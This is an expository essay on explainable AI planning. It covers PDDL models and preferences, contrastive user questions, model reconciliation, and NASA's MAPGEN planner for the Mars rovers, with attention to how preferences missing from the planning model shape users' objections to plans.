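# Explaining a planner's decisions: missing preferences and minimal change to the planning problem

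## Planning problems, plans and preferences

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with working out a course of action in advance. A person describes a situation, the actions available in it and the result they want, and a program called a planner searches for actions that lead from the situation to the result. Engineers have applied planners to power grids, air traffic, mining and underwater robots. Such a planner works from an explicit model that people wrote and others can read, and in that respect it is much less opaque than a neural network, but its plans still puzzle the people who have to approve them. In the late 2010s, a subfield called explainable AI planning grew up around the questions these people ask.

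Some of those questions arise because the user wants something that nobody wrote into the model. The plan then meets every requirement in the model, but the user is still unhappy with it. Understanding how this can happen requires knowing what a model contains and where the user's wish could have been included.

### From facts and actions to a valid plan

Gigante, Leofante and Micheli (2025), in *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning*, define a planning problem as P = ⟨F, A, I, G⟩. F is a set of facts, each true or false at any moment, such as "package p1 is at A". A is a set of actions. Each action has a precondition, a formula over F that must hold before the action can take place, and a set of effects, which make particular facts true or false. The initial state I assigns a truth value to every fact in F. The goal condition G is a formula over F that must hold when the plan ends.

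A simple example is DriverLog, a standard test domain in which drivers and trucks move packages between places. *Learning Partially Observable Deterministic Action Models* (2014) prints its definition. The preconditions for loading an object onto a truck are that the truck and the object are at the same location. The effects are that the object is in the truck and no longer at that location. Driving requires a driver at the wheel and a path between the two places. Anything not listed in an action's effects stays the same, so loading a truck does not change its location.

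With these components, one can compute the outcome of any sequence of actions. Applying action a₀ to the initial state s₀ = I gives state s₁, applying a₁ to s₁ gives s₂, and so on. The sequence is a valid plan if each action's precondition holds in the state where the action is applied and G holds in the last state, sₙ. A sequence is either valid or not, and one can check this without knowing how the planner found it.

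Researchers usually write such problems in PDDL, a language that Drew McDermott released in 1998 and that became the standard of the field. PDDL separates the domain, which contains the actions, from the problem, which contains the objects, initial state and goals, so one set of rules about trucks and packages can serve many delivery jobs. In *PDDL2.1*, Fox and Long (2011) describe the version that added time, which they developed for a planning competition in 2002. An action now has a duration, and each of its conditions must hold at its start, at its end or throughout. Actions can overlap, so a plan becomes a schedule, and its makespan is the time at which the last action ends. Fox and Long kept to McDermott's maxim of "physics, not advice", meaning that a model describes what can happen and gives no hints about how to search. A model can still state what the user wants, in other parts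 of the language.

### Ranking valid plans

A delivery job usually has many valid plans, and the plan metric ranks them. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) treat the metric as a function from plans to real numbers, by default the makespan. An optimal plan is a valid plan that no other valid plan beats under the metric. Fox and Long point out that changing the metric may make an entirely different plan optimal, even though the initial state and the goals are the same.

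They add that a metric can use only quantities the model already records, which matters a good deal for missing preferences. In one of their examples, a car and a truck move between European cities, and each drive adds to a record of the fuel used. A modeller can ask for the plan that burns the least fuel, or count the car's fuel double, but cannot ask for the shortest distance because no action in the domain records distance. Someone would first have to add that quantity and make every drive increase it.

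A metric does not guarantee an optimal plan. A and poorly designed metric can leave a problem with no optimal plan. For example, if the metric rewards fuel in the tank and refuelling is unlimited, refuelling again always improves the score. When a problem contains numeric quantities, no algorithm can determine in every case whether a plan exists, and in practice planners run out of time and memory long before this theoretical limit matters. Krarup and colleagues note that planners commonly return only one valid plan. Many entrants in the 2002 competition ignored the metric while searching and used it only to score the plans they found. Saying that a planner chose a plan may therefore mean little more than that it found that plan first.

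### Goals, constraints and preferences

A later extension, PDDL3, let modellers state preferences as well as requirements. Gerevini and Long (2006) set out its rules in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*. The clearest way to tell the different kinds of statement apart is by what happens to a plan that violates one.

A plan that violates a hard constraint is invalid, even if every package arrives. Hard constraints can come from physical limits, the law or a company's operating procedures. A plan that misses a goal is also invalid, but a goal ordinarily concerns the final state, whereas a hard constraint can apply to every state along the way.

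In PDDL3, a plan that violates a preference remains valid but incurs a penalty. The statement of a preference counts as true in every state, so it can never make a plan invalid. A separate term in the metric records whether the preferred property held and multiplies any violation by a weight. In Gerevini and Long's worked example, three preferences, p1, p2 and p3, have weights of 10, 5 and 1. A plan that violates p1 and p3 scores 11, while a plan that violates p2 and p3 scores 6 and is better, since lower scores are preferred. Weights can be hard to set because a preference outranks makespan in every case only if its weight exceeds any makespan that could occur, and the modeller may not know that bound.

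The metric itself is not something a plan can violate. A plan scores well on it or badly.

Preferences and metrics are still closely related. *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* (2014) shows that a problem with soft goals, which are preferences about the final state, has an equivalent problem with action costs and no soft goals. The lowest-cost plan for the rewritten problem corresponds to the highest-utility plan for the original. The search can therefore treat a preference as one more contribution to the score, but a user sees it as a property they can identify in a plan and give up if satisfying it requires too great a sacrifice elsewhere.

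### Two drivers, two trucks, two packages

Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni (2018), in *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions*, built a small example on DriverLog. Drivers d1 and d2, trucks t1 and t2 and packages p1 and p2 are all at location A. Package p1 has to go to B and package p2 to C. The planner returned this plan:

| Time | Truck t1 | Truck t2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | d2 boards at A | d1 boards at A |
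| 10–20 | load p2 at A | load p1 at A |
| 20–50 | drive from A to C | drive from A to B |
| 52–62 | unload p2 at C | unload p1 at B |

The makespan is the latest finishing time of any action. Both unloadings start at 52 and last 10, so the makespan is 52 + 10 = 62. This includes the gap of two time units between the end of the drives at 50 and the start of the unloading.

The plan is valid but may not be optimal. *The 3rd International Planning Competition* (2011) describes DriverLog as allowing people to load a truck with or without a driver present. Under that rule, boarding and loading could happen at the same time, which would save 10 time units. The rules behind this plan may have been stricter. The example doesn't depend on whether the plan is optimal, since Borgo and colleagues hold that a planner can't be expected to produce optimal plans when a problem involves times and real numbers.

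The user in the example would like to keep one truck in reserve, but the problem doesn't include this preference. Its goals specify the packages' destinations but not the trucks' final locations. If the metric is makespan, as it was for the competition's temporal versions of DriverLog, it even favours using both trucks, because they can make the two deliveries at the same time.

A modeller could have written the wish into the problem, but its effect would have depended on its form. As a hard constraint ("at least one truck stays at A throughout"), it would make the plan above invalid. As a goal ("at least one truck is at A at the end"), it would also rule out this plan, since the trucks finish at B and C, but it would allow a plan that sends both trucks out and brings one back, leaving no truck in reserve while both are away. As a preference with a weight of, say, 20 added to the makespan,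 it would leave the plan valid with a score of 82. Gerevini and Long's examples include the opposite preference, that each truck be used, with a weight of 3.

PDDL3 can express preferences of this kind, but this one is missing from the problem. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) take the view that planning is also an iterative process that starts before people have fully settled their goals and preferences. If they are right, missing preferences are ordinary, and explanations help people work out what they want as well as reassuring them.

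### Why the obvious explanations fail this user

Krarup and colleagues observe that a plan shows how to reach a goal but leaves out the reasons for the choices in it. For example, the user might ask why the plan loads p1 onto t2.

One could explain the decision by describing the search. Many planners build plans forward from the initial state. For each state they reach, they estimate the remaining distance to the goal, often by solving a simplified version of the problem, and they extend the plan that looks most promising. The explanation would then be that loading p1 onto t2 led to a state with a good estimate. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, criticize this kind of explanation because it uses the wrong vocabulary for a user, and because "because it got me closer to the goal" only states the obvious. Loading p1 onto t1 would also have brought it closer to B. Chakraborti,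 Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, consider explanations of the algorithm useful to the people who design and debug planners, but not to end users. In the delivery example, even a complete record of the search would not address the user's concern, because the wish for a reserve truck played no part in the search.

Causal links look more promising. A causal link runs from an action to a later action, or to a goal, that depends on one of its effects. For example, loading p1 onto t2 puts p1 in t2, which is required for unloading it at B, and the unloading achieves the goal of having p1 at B. In a long plan, such a chain can be informative. Fox and colleagues describe an electricity network where the planner reverses the current through a transformer early in the afternoon, hours before the evening peak that makes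 the step necessary. By the evening, demand is so high that the network can no longer change its configuration. An operator who sees only the afternoon step would want to know that it prepares for the evening peak.

The user with the two trucks already understands the purpose of the loading. If p1 went on t1, the causal links would run through t1 to the same goal, and any valid plan for this delivery will contain some such chain. Causal links show how the actions within one plan support each other, but this user needs a comparison between plans. Borgo and colleagues likewise distinguish describing how a plan works from explaining why the planner suggested it. Comparing plans requires a standard. Fox and colleagues note that one plan may take longer than another but cost less, and that which is better depends on the relative value of time and money. For this delivery, the standard includes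 keeping a truck in reserve, which so far only the user knows.

A user's objection to a single action in a plan leaves open how to identify the missing preference and how much to change the planning problem in response. Adding one requirement to the original problem looks like a small change, while moving a driver, rewriting an action's preconditions or replacing the metric may look like larger ones. Gigante and colleagues require the modifications to be minimal, which presupposes a way to measure them. The right measure may well depend on whether the mistake lies in the planner's model or in the user's.

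## Why a user questions a plan

The user who wanted a truck in reserve might first ask why the plan loads p1 onto t2. Others could ask the same question for different reasons. One might believe that t2 is out of service, another might think that a single truck could make both deliveries just as quickly, and a new employee might want to know how dispatchers assign loads. An answer that satisfies one of them may be useless to the others, and not all of them have noticed something missing from the planning problem.

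### Contrastive questions and foils

The explanation a user wants for a plan depends on what they expected instead. A user can make that expectation explicit by asking a contrastive question, "why A rather than B?". The philosopher Peter Lipton called what happened (A) the fact and what did not happen (B) the foil.

Miller's survey of research on how people explain things, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), uses an example to show why the foil matters. Someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that equally well. Lipton's rule was that an answer must cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil.

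The answer to the question about p1 also depends on the foil. If the foil is loading p1 onto t1, the answer concerns the two trucks' routes, and if it is leaving t2 at A, the answer concerns how much time the second truck saves. Only the second foil suggests that the user wants a reserve truck, and a user who just asks "why load p1 onto t2?" has stated neither foil. Krarup and colleagues treat a foil as a constraint that the plan fails to satisfy, such as "t2 stays at A", so a user can insist on one without having worked out a complete alternative plan.

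Lipton argued that contrastive questions are easier to answer than requests for a complete explanation, because only the difference needs explaining. Most researchers read every why-question as contrastive, even when the speaker doesn't state the foil. Van Bouwel and Weber disagree, arguing that some why-questions ask about a plain fact and call for an unbroken causal chain. The electricity operator who wonders about the afternoon step may be asking such a question.

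Fox and colleagues listed six questions that users may ask about a planner's behaviour. The most basic is "Why did you do that?" In a long plan, a causal link may be enough to answer it, but in a short one, Fox and colleagues think the user probably has an unstated alternative in mind. Users state the alternative when they ask "Why didn't you do something else?", and a good answer shows either that a plan using it has a flaw or that the original plan is no worse. Users can also ask why the plan is more efficient, safer or cheaper than their alternative, which specifies the measure for comparing the two.

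The remaining questions on the list concern planning failures and replanning. "Why can't you do that?" arises when the planner finds no plan, and a full answer would prove that none exists. During execution, users may ask why they need to replan, and the answer is a condition that the remaining actions relied on and that no longer holds. They may also ask why they don't need to replan after something surprising happens, and the answer has to show that the event is harmless or that the model had predicted it.

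Fox and colleagues regard a request for explanation as an attempt to obtain knowledge that the user lacks and believes the system has. This describes a user who is mistaken about the roads, but not the user who wants a reserve truck, because that user has knowledge the planner lacks.

### How a user and a planner come to disagree

Krarup and colleagues give a formal account that covers both situations. The user has a planning model, Πᴴ, and the planner has another, Πᴾ. Each also has a planning capability, written Cᴴ and Cᴾ, which takes a model and returns a plan or, if the task is too hard, returns nothing. A planner's capability depends on its search method, time and memory. A person's depends on how well they understand the problem and how much patience they have for it. User and planner disagree when

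Cᴴ(Πᴴ) ≠ Cᴾ(Πᴾ),

that is, when the plans that come out are different or when at least one side has no plan.

The user's model and the planner's model must use the same names for actions, facts and objects so that the planner can interpret the user's question. Everything else can differ, including the durations, preconditions and effects of actions, the initial state, the goals and the metric. A disagreement can therefore come from different models, different capabilities, or both.

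Suppose several users ask why the plan uses t2 instead of leaving it at A. One thinks the road to C passes through B, which is a false belief about the initial state. Another knows the roads but hasn't worked out that a single truck would have to make the deliveries one after the other. A third cares about fuel rather than makespan, and a fourth wants t2 kept in reserve. A fifth has no objection and is just curious. The plan may also be poor. For example, if the rules allow loading without a driver, a user could rightly ask why loading starts at 10 rather than at 0.

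| Cause of the question | An answer that would satisfy the user | An observation that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| False belief about the actions or the initial state | The correct fact | The user's alternative depends on the false belief, and the objection disappears once they learn the fact |
| Limited reasoning by the user | A worked comparison of the two plans | The user already agrees with all the facts and drops the objection on seeing their consequences |
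| Suboptimal planner | An admission, and the better plan | The alternative is valid in the planner's model and scores better on the planner's own metric |
| Different metric or un-modelled preference | A plan that gives the user what they want, and its price | The user accepts the facts and the comparison but still wants the alternative |
| Curiosity | Any informative account of the alternatives | The user has no alternative to defend and is content with the original plan |

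Of these causes, only a suboptimal planner can be established without asking the user anything more. If a valid alternative scores better on the metric than the planner's plan, the planner's plan is suboptimal. But if the planner looks for a better plan and fails to find one, a better plan may still exist.

The other causes show up in the user's reactions, which are harder to interpret. If the user still objects after a full comparison, that suggests a missing preference, but the user might instead know a fact that the modeller left out, such as that t2 has worn brakes. Asking what would change the user's mind can separate the two, since new brakes would satisfy only the user who was worried about the brakes. A single objection also doesn't show whether the user has a different metric or a preference, because a plan that uses one truck may both save fuel and leave a truck in reserve. Over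 several comparisons, a user who cares about fuel will keep choosing the plan that uses less of it, whereas a user who wants a reserve will stop caring about fuel once a truck stays at A.

A user who drops an objection may have been persuaded by the answer or may have given up. Krarup and colleagues admit that their system cannot distinguish these cases. Users may adopt the original plan, adopt one of the alternatives, or leave convinced that their own plan is better, and the system has no access to the model or the reasoning behind that decision.

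The definition of disagreement is also broad. If the trucks are identical, swapping their loads gives a plan with the same makespan of 62, but a user who expected that plan still counts as disagreeing with the planner. So does a user with no plan in mind. The inequality therefore identifies when someone might ask a question, but it doesn't imply that anyone has made a mistake.

*Planning as an Iterative Process*, by Smith, draws on activity planning for NASA's Mars rovers. According to Krarup and colleagues, Smith argued that questions about mission plans often arise because the users and the planner have different preferences. This is an experienced practitioner's judgement, and a count of how often each cause occurs would be better evidence.

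### What 168 questions can reveal

Krarup and colleagues counted the questions asked by 15 people aged 21 to 39, whom they recruited through Prolific, a website that finds research participants, and paid £10 each. None had a background in planning. The participants watched animations of three plans, in which a family of five crossed a river by boat, trucks and aeroplanes delivered six packages, and a robot arranged objects on a grid. They replayed each video until they ran out of questions, noting the moment that prompted each question and, where applicable, their reason for asking it. They could ask anything about the river crossing, but were told to ask only about decisions or actions in the other two plans. On average, a participant asked 11 questions and took 44 minutes.

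| Question word | River crossing | Package delivery | Robot on a grid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 65 | 50 | 42 | 157 |
| How | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| What | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 67 | 54 | 47 | 168 |

The share of why-questions was highest, at 97%, for the video without the instruction to ask about decisions, so that instruction probably didn't produce them.

Krarup and colleagues tested the totals against the hypothesis that all three kinds of question are equally common, in which case each would occur 56 times. The chi-square statistic is the sum of the squared deviations from 56, each divided by 56: 101²/56 + 51²/56 + 50²/56 = 273.25. With two degrees of freedom, this gives p < 0.001. The calculation is correct, but the test assumes that the 168 questions are independent, and they came from only 15 people, so the p-value is too low. The gap is so wide that these participants'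 preference for "why" is hardly in doubt, but the test is weaker evidence about other people than the p-value suggests.

The researchers then sorted the questions by fact and foil.

| Type of question | Count |
|---|---|
| Why does the plan include action A, rather than leave it out? | 75 |
| Why does the plan take action A in this state, rather than action B? | 35 |
| Why does the plan leave out action A, rather than include it? | 17 |
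| Why do actions A and B come in this order, rather than the reverse? | 10 |
| Why does action A happen outside a time window, rather than only within it? | 6 |
| Why does action A happen at this time, rather than at least some amount earlier or later? | 6 |
| Why does action A not happen within a time window, rather than happening there? | 2 |
| Not contrastive, or out of scope | 17 |

These counts total 168 and are the same in the preprint and in the version published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. The last row contains the 11 how- and what-questions and six why-questions about other matters, such as a square changing colour in the animation. The published article reports that 89.9% of the questions (151 of 168) were contrastive why-questions. This figure excludes those six why-questions, although the researchers considered them contrastive too. Including them would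 raise it to 93.5% (157 of 168). The journal version also swaps the labels FQ4 and FQ5 between its table of counts and its later definitions, so identifying a type by its wording is safer.

The coding rules weaken the main result more than any of this. If a participant named no alternative, the researchers supplied one by negating the fact, so "why did the truck go there?" became "why did the truck go there, rather than not go there?". They also classified every how- and what-question as non-contrastive. Under these rules, almost any why-question about an action counts as contrastive, including the plain-fact questions that Van Bouwel and Weber describe. The clearest evidence that users had an alternative in mind is the 35 questions, about a fifth of the total, that named a different action.

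The study classified the questions by form, not motive, so it does not show how many came from each cause of disagreement. One participant asked why the son had swapped places with the fisherman and added that the fisherman should have picked up the daughter. This person may have misunderstood the rules about the boat, overlooked a consequence of them, spotted a better plan or just preferred that crossing. The participants' written reasons might have helped to identify the cause, but the article does not report them. Missing preferences were also unlikely to appear, because the participants were watching an animated puzzle and had no resources of their own, such as trucks, to keep in reserve.

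Whether "why" questions dominate may also depend on the setting. In a study cited by Krarup and colleagues, people assessed an agent that played the computer game StarCraft, and over 70% of their questions were "what" questions, mostly aimed at uncovering hidden information. In another study, people learning an unfamiliar tool mainly asked for definitions. When engineers introduced a planner to automate drilling, users first asked general questions to check the model and asked about particular actions only later, once they trusted it. In a pilot study, Fouilhé and colleagues found that lay users often struggled to formulate questions at all and asked only a narrow range. The result is nevertheless stated more firmly in later work. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review on explaining robots' decisions, presents it as established that people's questions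 about plans are contrastive.

### Correcting the user's beliefs

If a question comes from a false belief, the natural remedy is to correct the belief. Chakraborti, Sreedharan, Zhang and Kambhampati based a method on this in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017). They pointed out that a user may not know the planner's actual goal, the current state or how the actions work, so the best plan in the planner's model looks poor in the user's. The planner could choose a somewhat worse plan that is closer to what the user expects. In model reconciliation, it instead keeps its plan and gives the user information until the plan looks right to them.

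Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021), in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, set out the definitions. Let M be the planner's model and M_h its estimate of what the user takes that model to be. Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, and C*(M) the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The plan in question, π*, is optimal for the planner, so C(π*, M) = C*(M). An explanation is a set of changes that turns M_h into an updated model M′ in which the plan is optimal as well:

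C(π*, M′) = C*(M′).

An explanation with this property is complete. Sreedharan and colleagues measure its size by breaking each model into elementary statements, such as "the initial state contains fact f", "action a has precondition f" or "action a has cost c". If Γ(M) is the set of such statements for a model M, the size of an explanation is |Γ(M′) Δ Γ(M_h)|, the number of statements in one set but not the other. A minimally complete explanation is a complete explanation of the smallest possible size.

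One example involves Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. To carry a block to another location, the robot's best plan is to pick up the block, tuck, move and put the block down. The user doesn't know that moving has these preconditions, or that tucking lowers the torso, and so wonders why the robot tucks its arm. The robot's model and the user's differ in three statements, but correcting one is enough. Once the user learns that moving requires a tucked arm, they can no longer think of a shorter plan.

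An algorithm finds such explanations by starting from the user's model and correcting it one step at a time toward the planner's model. After each correction, it checks whether the plan is now optimal by solving a new planning problem. It tries smaller sets of corrections before larger ones, so the first set that makes the plan optimal is minimal.

A small explanation can stop working when the user learns more. If the user later finds out that moving also requires a lowered torso, but still doesn't know that tucking lowers it, they will expect a separate crouching action and the plan will look wrong again. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore define a minimally monotonic explanation, the smallest one that remains complete whatever else the user learns about the planner's model. For Fetch it has two statements, that tucking lowers the torso and that moving requires a lowered torso, and neither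 is the single statement from the shorter explanation. There can also be several minimal explanations. In an earlier study by the same group, people interpreted theoretically equivalent explanations differently and preferred those about the effects of actions, a difference that counting changes doesn't capture.

There is some evidence that the approach works with people. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) summarises studies in which participants looked at planning problems drawn on maps, understood explanations of this kind and thought them necessary. However, a blocked corridor on a map is a matter of fact, and one would expect the method to do well with facts.

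### When the planner's model is incomplete

In *A Logic-Based Explanation Generation Framework for Classical and Hybrid Planning Problems*, Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2022) explicitly assume that the planner's model is correct and complete, and that only the user's may contain errors or gaps. Sreedharan and colleagues, by contrast, write that the planner's model need not be true and that a longer dialogue might end with correcting it. *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (2019) assumes that the robot is right but notes that an explanation may lead someone to report an error in the robot's model. In all three accounts, however, the explanation itself changes only the user's model.

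Sreedharan and colleagues require every change to agree with the planner's model because otherwise the system could make its plan look optimal by telling the user things that are false in that model. But this requirement also makes the method unsuitable for a missing preference or goal.

In the delivery problem, a plan can be optimal for the problem as written and still look invalid to a user who mistakenly thinks that the problem includes the goal of having a truck at A at the end. The smallest repair deletes only that goal from the user's model, so the explanation amounts to telling them that nobody asked for a truck at A. This is true, and it may prompt the user to have the goal added, but it gives them no reason to accept the plan.

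Now suppose the user knows that the problem omits this goal. Their idea of the planner's model is accurate and the plan is optimal in it, so the minimally complete explanation is empty. But the user still wants a truck at A. Adding the goal to the planner's model would change one statement, as would deleting it from the user's model, but the algorithm does not include that option. Minimizing the change does not determine which model to change, so someone has to decide that first.

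Later work has mostly relaxed a different assumption, that the planner knows what the user believes. Sreedharan and colleagues allow for a set of possible user models. If k statements are uncertain, there are up to 2ᵏ such models, and the planner can look for one explanation that works for all of them or ask questions to narrow them down. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) describes a dialogue in which the planner offers an explanation and learns about the user's model from the response. The paper still treats that model as an approximation of the planner's. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) argues that people who use assistive robots can't be expected to write down everything they believe, and uses a language model to predict the relevant differences from the user's query. Vasileiou and colleagues express both models as logical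 formulas, which extends the method to problems with durations and continuous change.

These extensions make it easier to find out what the user has got wrong. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes correcting the robot's model as well as the person's, since neither is likely to be complete at the start. It represents the robot's model in PDDL and uses a language model to handle the conversation. A framework like this could in principle incorporate a missing preference. Krarup and colleagues similarly acknowledge that reconciliation in general could treat preferences and metrics as part of the model, but that these parts had received little attention as of 2021. Their own system avoids needing the user's model by temporarily adding the foil to the planner's problem and solving it again.

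### Whose goals the model serves

A model can leave out what the user wants through oversight, but also because somebody else shaped the problem for their own purposes. *Who Am I Dealing With?* (Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered, 2025) extends model reconciliation to this second case. In the paper's example, an operator helps a robot to reach a flag, and the robot looks for the route with the fewest steps. The designer of the environment wants the operator to see advertisements, so the designer turns the robot to face left and places boxes that make one passage too narrow. The robot's best route then runs past the ads.

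An ordinary explanation would tell the operator that the robot is too wide to fit through the gap. This is correct but leaves out why the gap is narrow. Caglar and colleagues add a second part, which first shows that every optimal plan in the current environment achieves the designer's goal. It then identifies facts under the designer's control that, had they been different, would have allowed an optimal plan that avoids the ads. They look for the fewest total changes across the whole explanation. They expect that an independent system working for the user would usually have to produce the explanation, starting from a guess about what the designer wants, because a designer may prefer to keep such goals hidden.

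The researchers tested this on 120 people in three equal groups. One group received no explanation, one received facts about the robot, and one received those facts along with the designer's goal and methods. Each participant saw six scenarios and could accept the robot's recommended route, which passed the ads, or choose another. The pay was fixed, so the researchers assumed participants would want to finish quickly and would avoid the ads if they safely could.

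People trusted the designer more when they were given more explanation. Average trust on the study's scale was 0.65 without an explanation, 0.71 with facts about the robot, and 0.77 with the designer's goal added. But those told the goal were the least likely to act in what the researchers took to be their own interest. In the scenarios with two routes, 18.3% of them chose the one without ads, compared with 55.8% of those told only about the robot. In the scenarios with three routes, one of them impassable, the figures were 9.2% and 35%.

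Participants' comments suggest they understood the explanation and treated the designer's goal as part of their instructions. One said that avoiding the ads might mean "failing the brief". Caglar and colleagues also think the ads, which took only a few seconds each, were too minor a nuisance to make people resist. The result is weak evidence about how users would behave with more at stake. Still, it is a reason not to judge an explanation by how much trust it produces, and not to treat a user's acceptance of a plan as proof that the plan suits them. The robot's problem included the objective of taking the fewest steps and, through the layout, the designer's interest in the ads, but not the operator's wish to save time.

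## Preferences and goals left out of the model

The designer who put up the advertisements shaped the robot's problem on purpose, but a preference can also be left out by accident, as the wish for a reserve truck was. This can happen in at least four ways, and a user's question helps more with some than with others.

### Why a preference is missing

A preference may be missing because the user never stated it. A dispatcher who has kept one truck in reserve for years can forget that the modeller doesn't know this, or think it too obvious to mention. Users may also leave a preference out to save effort. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2011) studies tools that help people choose from a large catalogue, and assumes that people state a preference only when they expect it to change the results. Questions about the plan work well for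 finding unstated preferences, because the dispatcher notices and objects when a plan sends both trucks out. But if today's plan happens to leave a truck at A, nobody asks, and the preference stays out of the model until a later plan sends both trucks out.

In other cases the user is willing to state the preference, but the modelling language cannot express it. MAPGEN, the planner that NASA used for its Mars rovers, accepted only hard limits on time. Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, give the example of a spectrometer reading that must take place between 10:00 and 15:00, preferably as near to 12:00 as possible. A scientist could enter the limits but not the preference. They could also require three images of the atmosphere to be at least 30 minutes and at most six hours apart, but could not ask for the widest possible spacing. The operator would learn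 of the preference for 12:00 from a question such as "why is the reading at 14:30?" but would have nowhere to record it. They could add "start at 12:00" as a constraint, but that would turn the preference into a requirement.

Encoding a preference can also be too much work. Bresina and colleagues thought it infeasible to encode and use everything that makes a rover plan good. For instance, when the rover couldn't make every requested observation, scientists cared about which combination was least harmful to drop. With 20 requested observations, there are more than a million combinations to compare. Viappiani and colleagues describe the same difficulty for users. Building a precise model of what someone wants in a flat requires asking them a long series of questions, such as whether they would prefer 30 square metres an hour from the centre or 20 square metres five minutes away, and even professionals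 have given inconsistent answers to such questions. Objecting to a particular plan is much easier because the user only has to consider what that plan leaves out, but the objection reveals only the part of the preference that the plan violates.

Finally, the user may not have formed the preference yet. Viappiani and colleagues imagine someone shopping for a cheap notebook computer with a long battery life. The best matches all weigh about 3 kg, so the shopper never thinks about weight, although they might have paid more for a lighter machine if they had seen one. No question can reveal a preference that doesn't exist, but a plan, or the answer to a question about something else, can prompt the user to form one.

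These cases can be hard to tell apart in practice. A dispatcher who objects to an empty depot may not know whether they forgot to mention the reserve or only started to care about it when they saw the plan.

### MAPGEN on the Mars rovers

NASA landed two rovers on Mars in January 2004. Every day, scientists requested more observations than a rover had the time, energy and data storage to make. An operator, known as the Tactical Activity Planner, used MAPGEN to turn these requests into a plan for the next Martian day. The operator then presented the plan at a meeting of scientists and engineers, and had to be able to defend it against their criticism.

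MAPGEN offered three levels of automation. With "plan all", it searched for a plan that included as much of the requested science as possible. With "plan selected goals", the operator picked a few observations and MAPGEN fitted them into the existing plan. With "place selected goals", the operator picked one activity and an approximate time, and MAPGEN looked for a plan that placed the activity as close to that time as possible.

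Bresina and colleagues report that "plan all" did well by its own standard, producing plans with close to the best possible number of observations. Operators still rarely used it, and usually added observations a few at a time instead. They found the plans hard to explain at the meeting because the structure wasn't intuitive, and the plans often did poorly on preferences and other criteria that the model didn't contain.

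According to *Mission Operations Planning with Preferences* (Bresina, Khatib and McGann, 2006), scientists told the operators about some of their preferred times, which the planner had no record of. The operators then adjusted the plan by hand if they had time.

This is first-hand evidence from the people who built MAPGEN and watched trained staff use it on a real mission. It shows quite convincingly that a plan can score well on the encoded criteria and still not be one that people will use. It is weaker evidence of how much missing preferences contributed to the problem. Bresina and colleagues don't report how often operators used each command, and no comparison group used a version of "plan all" that included the preferences. They also report that adding observations in small groups eventually produced a similar result to "plan all". If so, the operators may have valued being able to follow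 the plan as it grew at least as much as any preference they could add along the way.

In *A Retrospective Snapshot of the Planning Processes in MER Operations*, Barrett, Bass and colleagues (2009) at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory report that, five years after the landing, the team was preparing outline plans in a spreadsheet before opening MAPGEN. Planning one Martian day's activities had at first taken up to four hours. With the outlines, planning as many as three days often took less than 45 minutes, and most of the work in MAPGEN was now inspecting the plan. The team had moved many of the choices to an earlier stage, where people could discuss them.

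Barrett and colleagues report that the constraints between activities made small adjustments easy but made it difficult to move an observation from one day to another. Scientists sometimes wanted such a move, but they rarely asked for it because it was difficult and time was short. A lack of requests therefore doesn't show that users have no further preferences, which matters for anyone who hopes to learn preferences from those requests.

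### Staying close to a reference schedule

MAPGEN had one way of accommodating preferences that nobody could write down, which its designers called minimum perturbation. When the planner changed a plan, it left everything else where it was where possible.

The method relies on a MAPGEN plan being a family of schedules. Each activity has an earliest and a latest possible start, and choosing a time for one activity narrows the range for others. MAPGEN shows the operator only one schedule, the valid one closest to a reference schedule that it keeps. The reference schedule is a list of activity times, which need not satisfy all the constraints.

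The scientists' own start times are the basis for the first reference schedule. MAPGEN first solves a simplified problem that contains only the scientists' constraints. It then goes through the start and end times one by one. If the scientists' time is t and the permitted range runs from l to u, it sets the time to

min(max(t, l), u),

which is t if t lies within the range and otherwise the nearer end of the range. After each choice, it recalculates the remaining ranges. Scientists could take advantage of this by, for example, setting every start time to the hour when solar power peaks.

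Suppose an operator drags the spectrometer reading to noon and MAPGEN then has to insert an arm movement before it that can't finish until 12:20. The reading can now start at any time from 12:20 to 15:00. A planner that checks only validity might put it at 14:30. MAPGEN would put it at 12:20, the permitted time closest to noon. When two activities must not overlap, it likewise chooses the order that departs less from the reference schedule.

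MAPGEN updates the reference schedule as the plan develops, so the schedule also includes changes the operator makes by hand. This protects preferences that users expressed only by moving activities. The planner has no information about why the reading is at noon, but it keeps the reading there unless a constraint prevents it or the operator moves it again.

Recording positions without reasons also has drawbacks. An activity that ended up at noon by accident gets the same protection as one that a scientist placed there deliberately. The reference schedule holds a separate time for each activity, so it can't represent a preference for spacing three images as widely as possible. If one image has to move, the other two stay where they are, even if moving them would restore the spacing. And once the reading's reference time has changed to 12:20, removing the arm movement doesn't cause MAPGEN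 to return the reading to noon.

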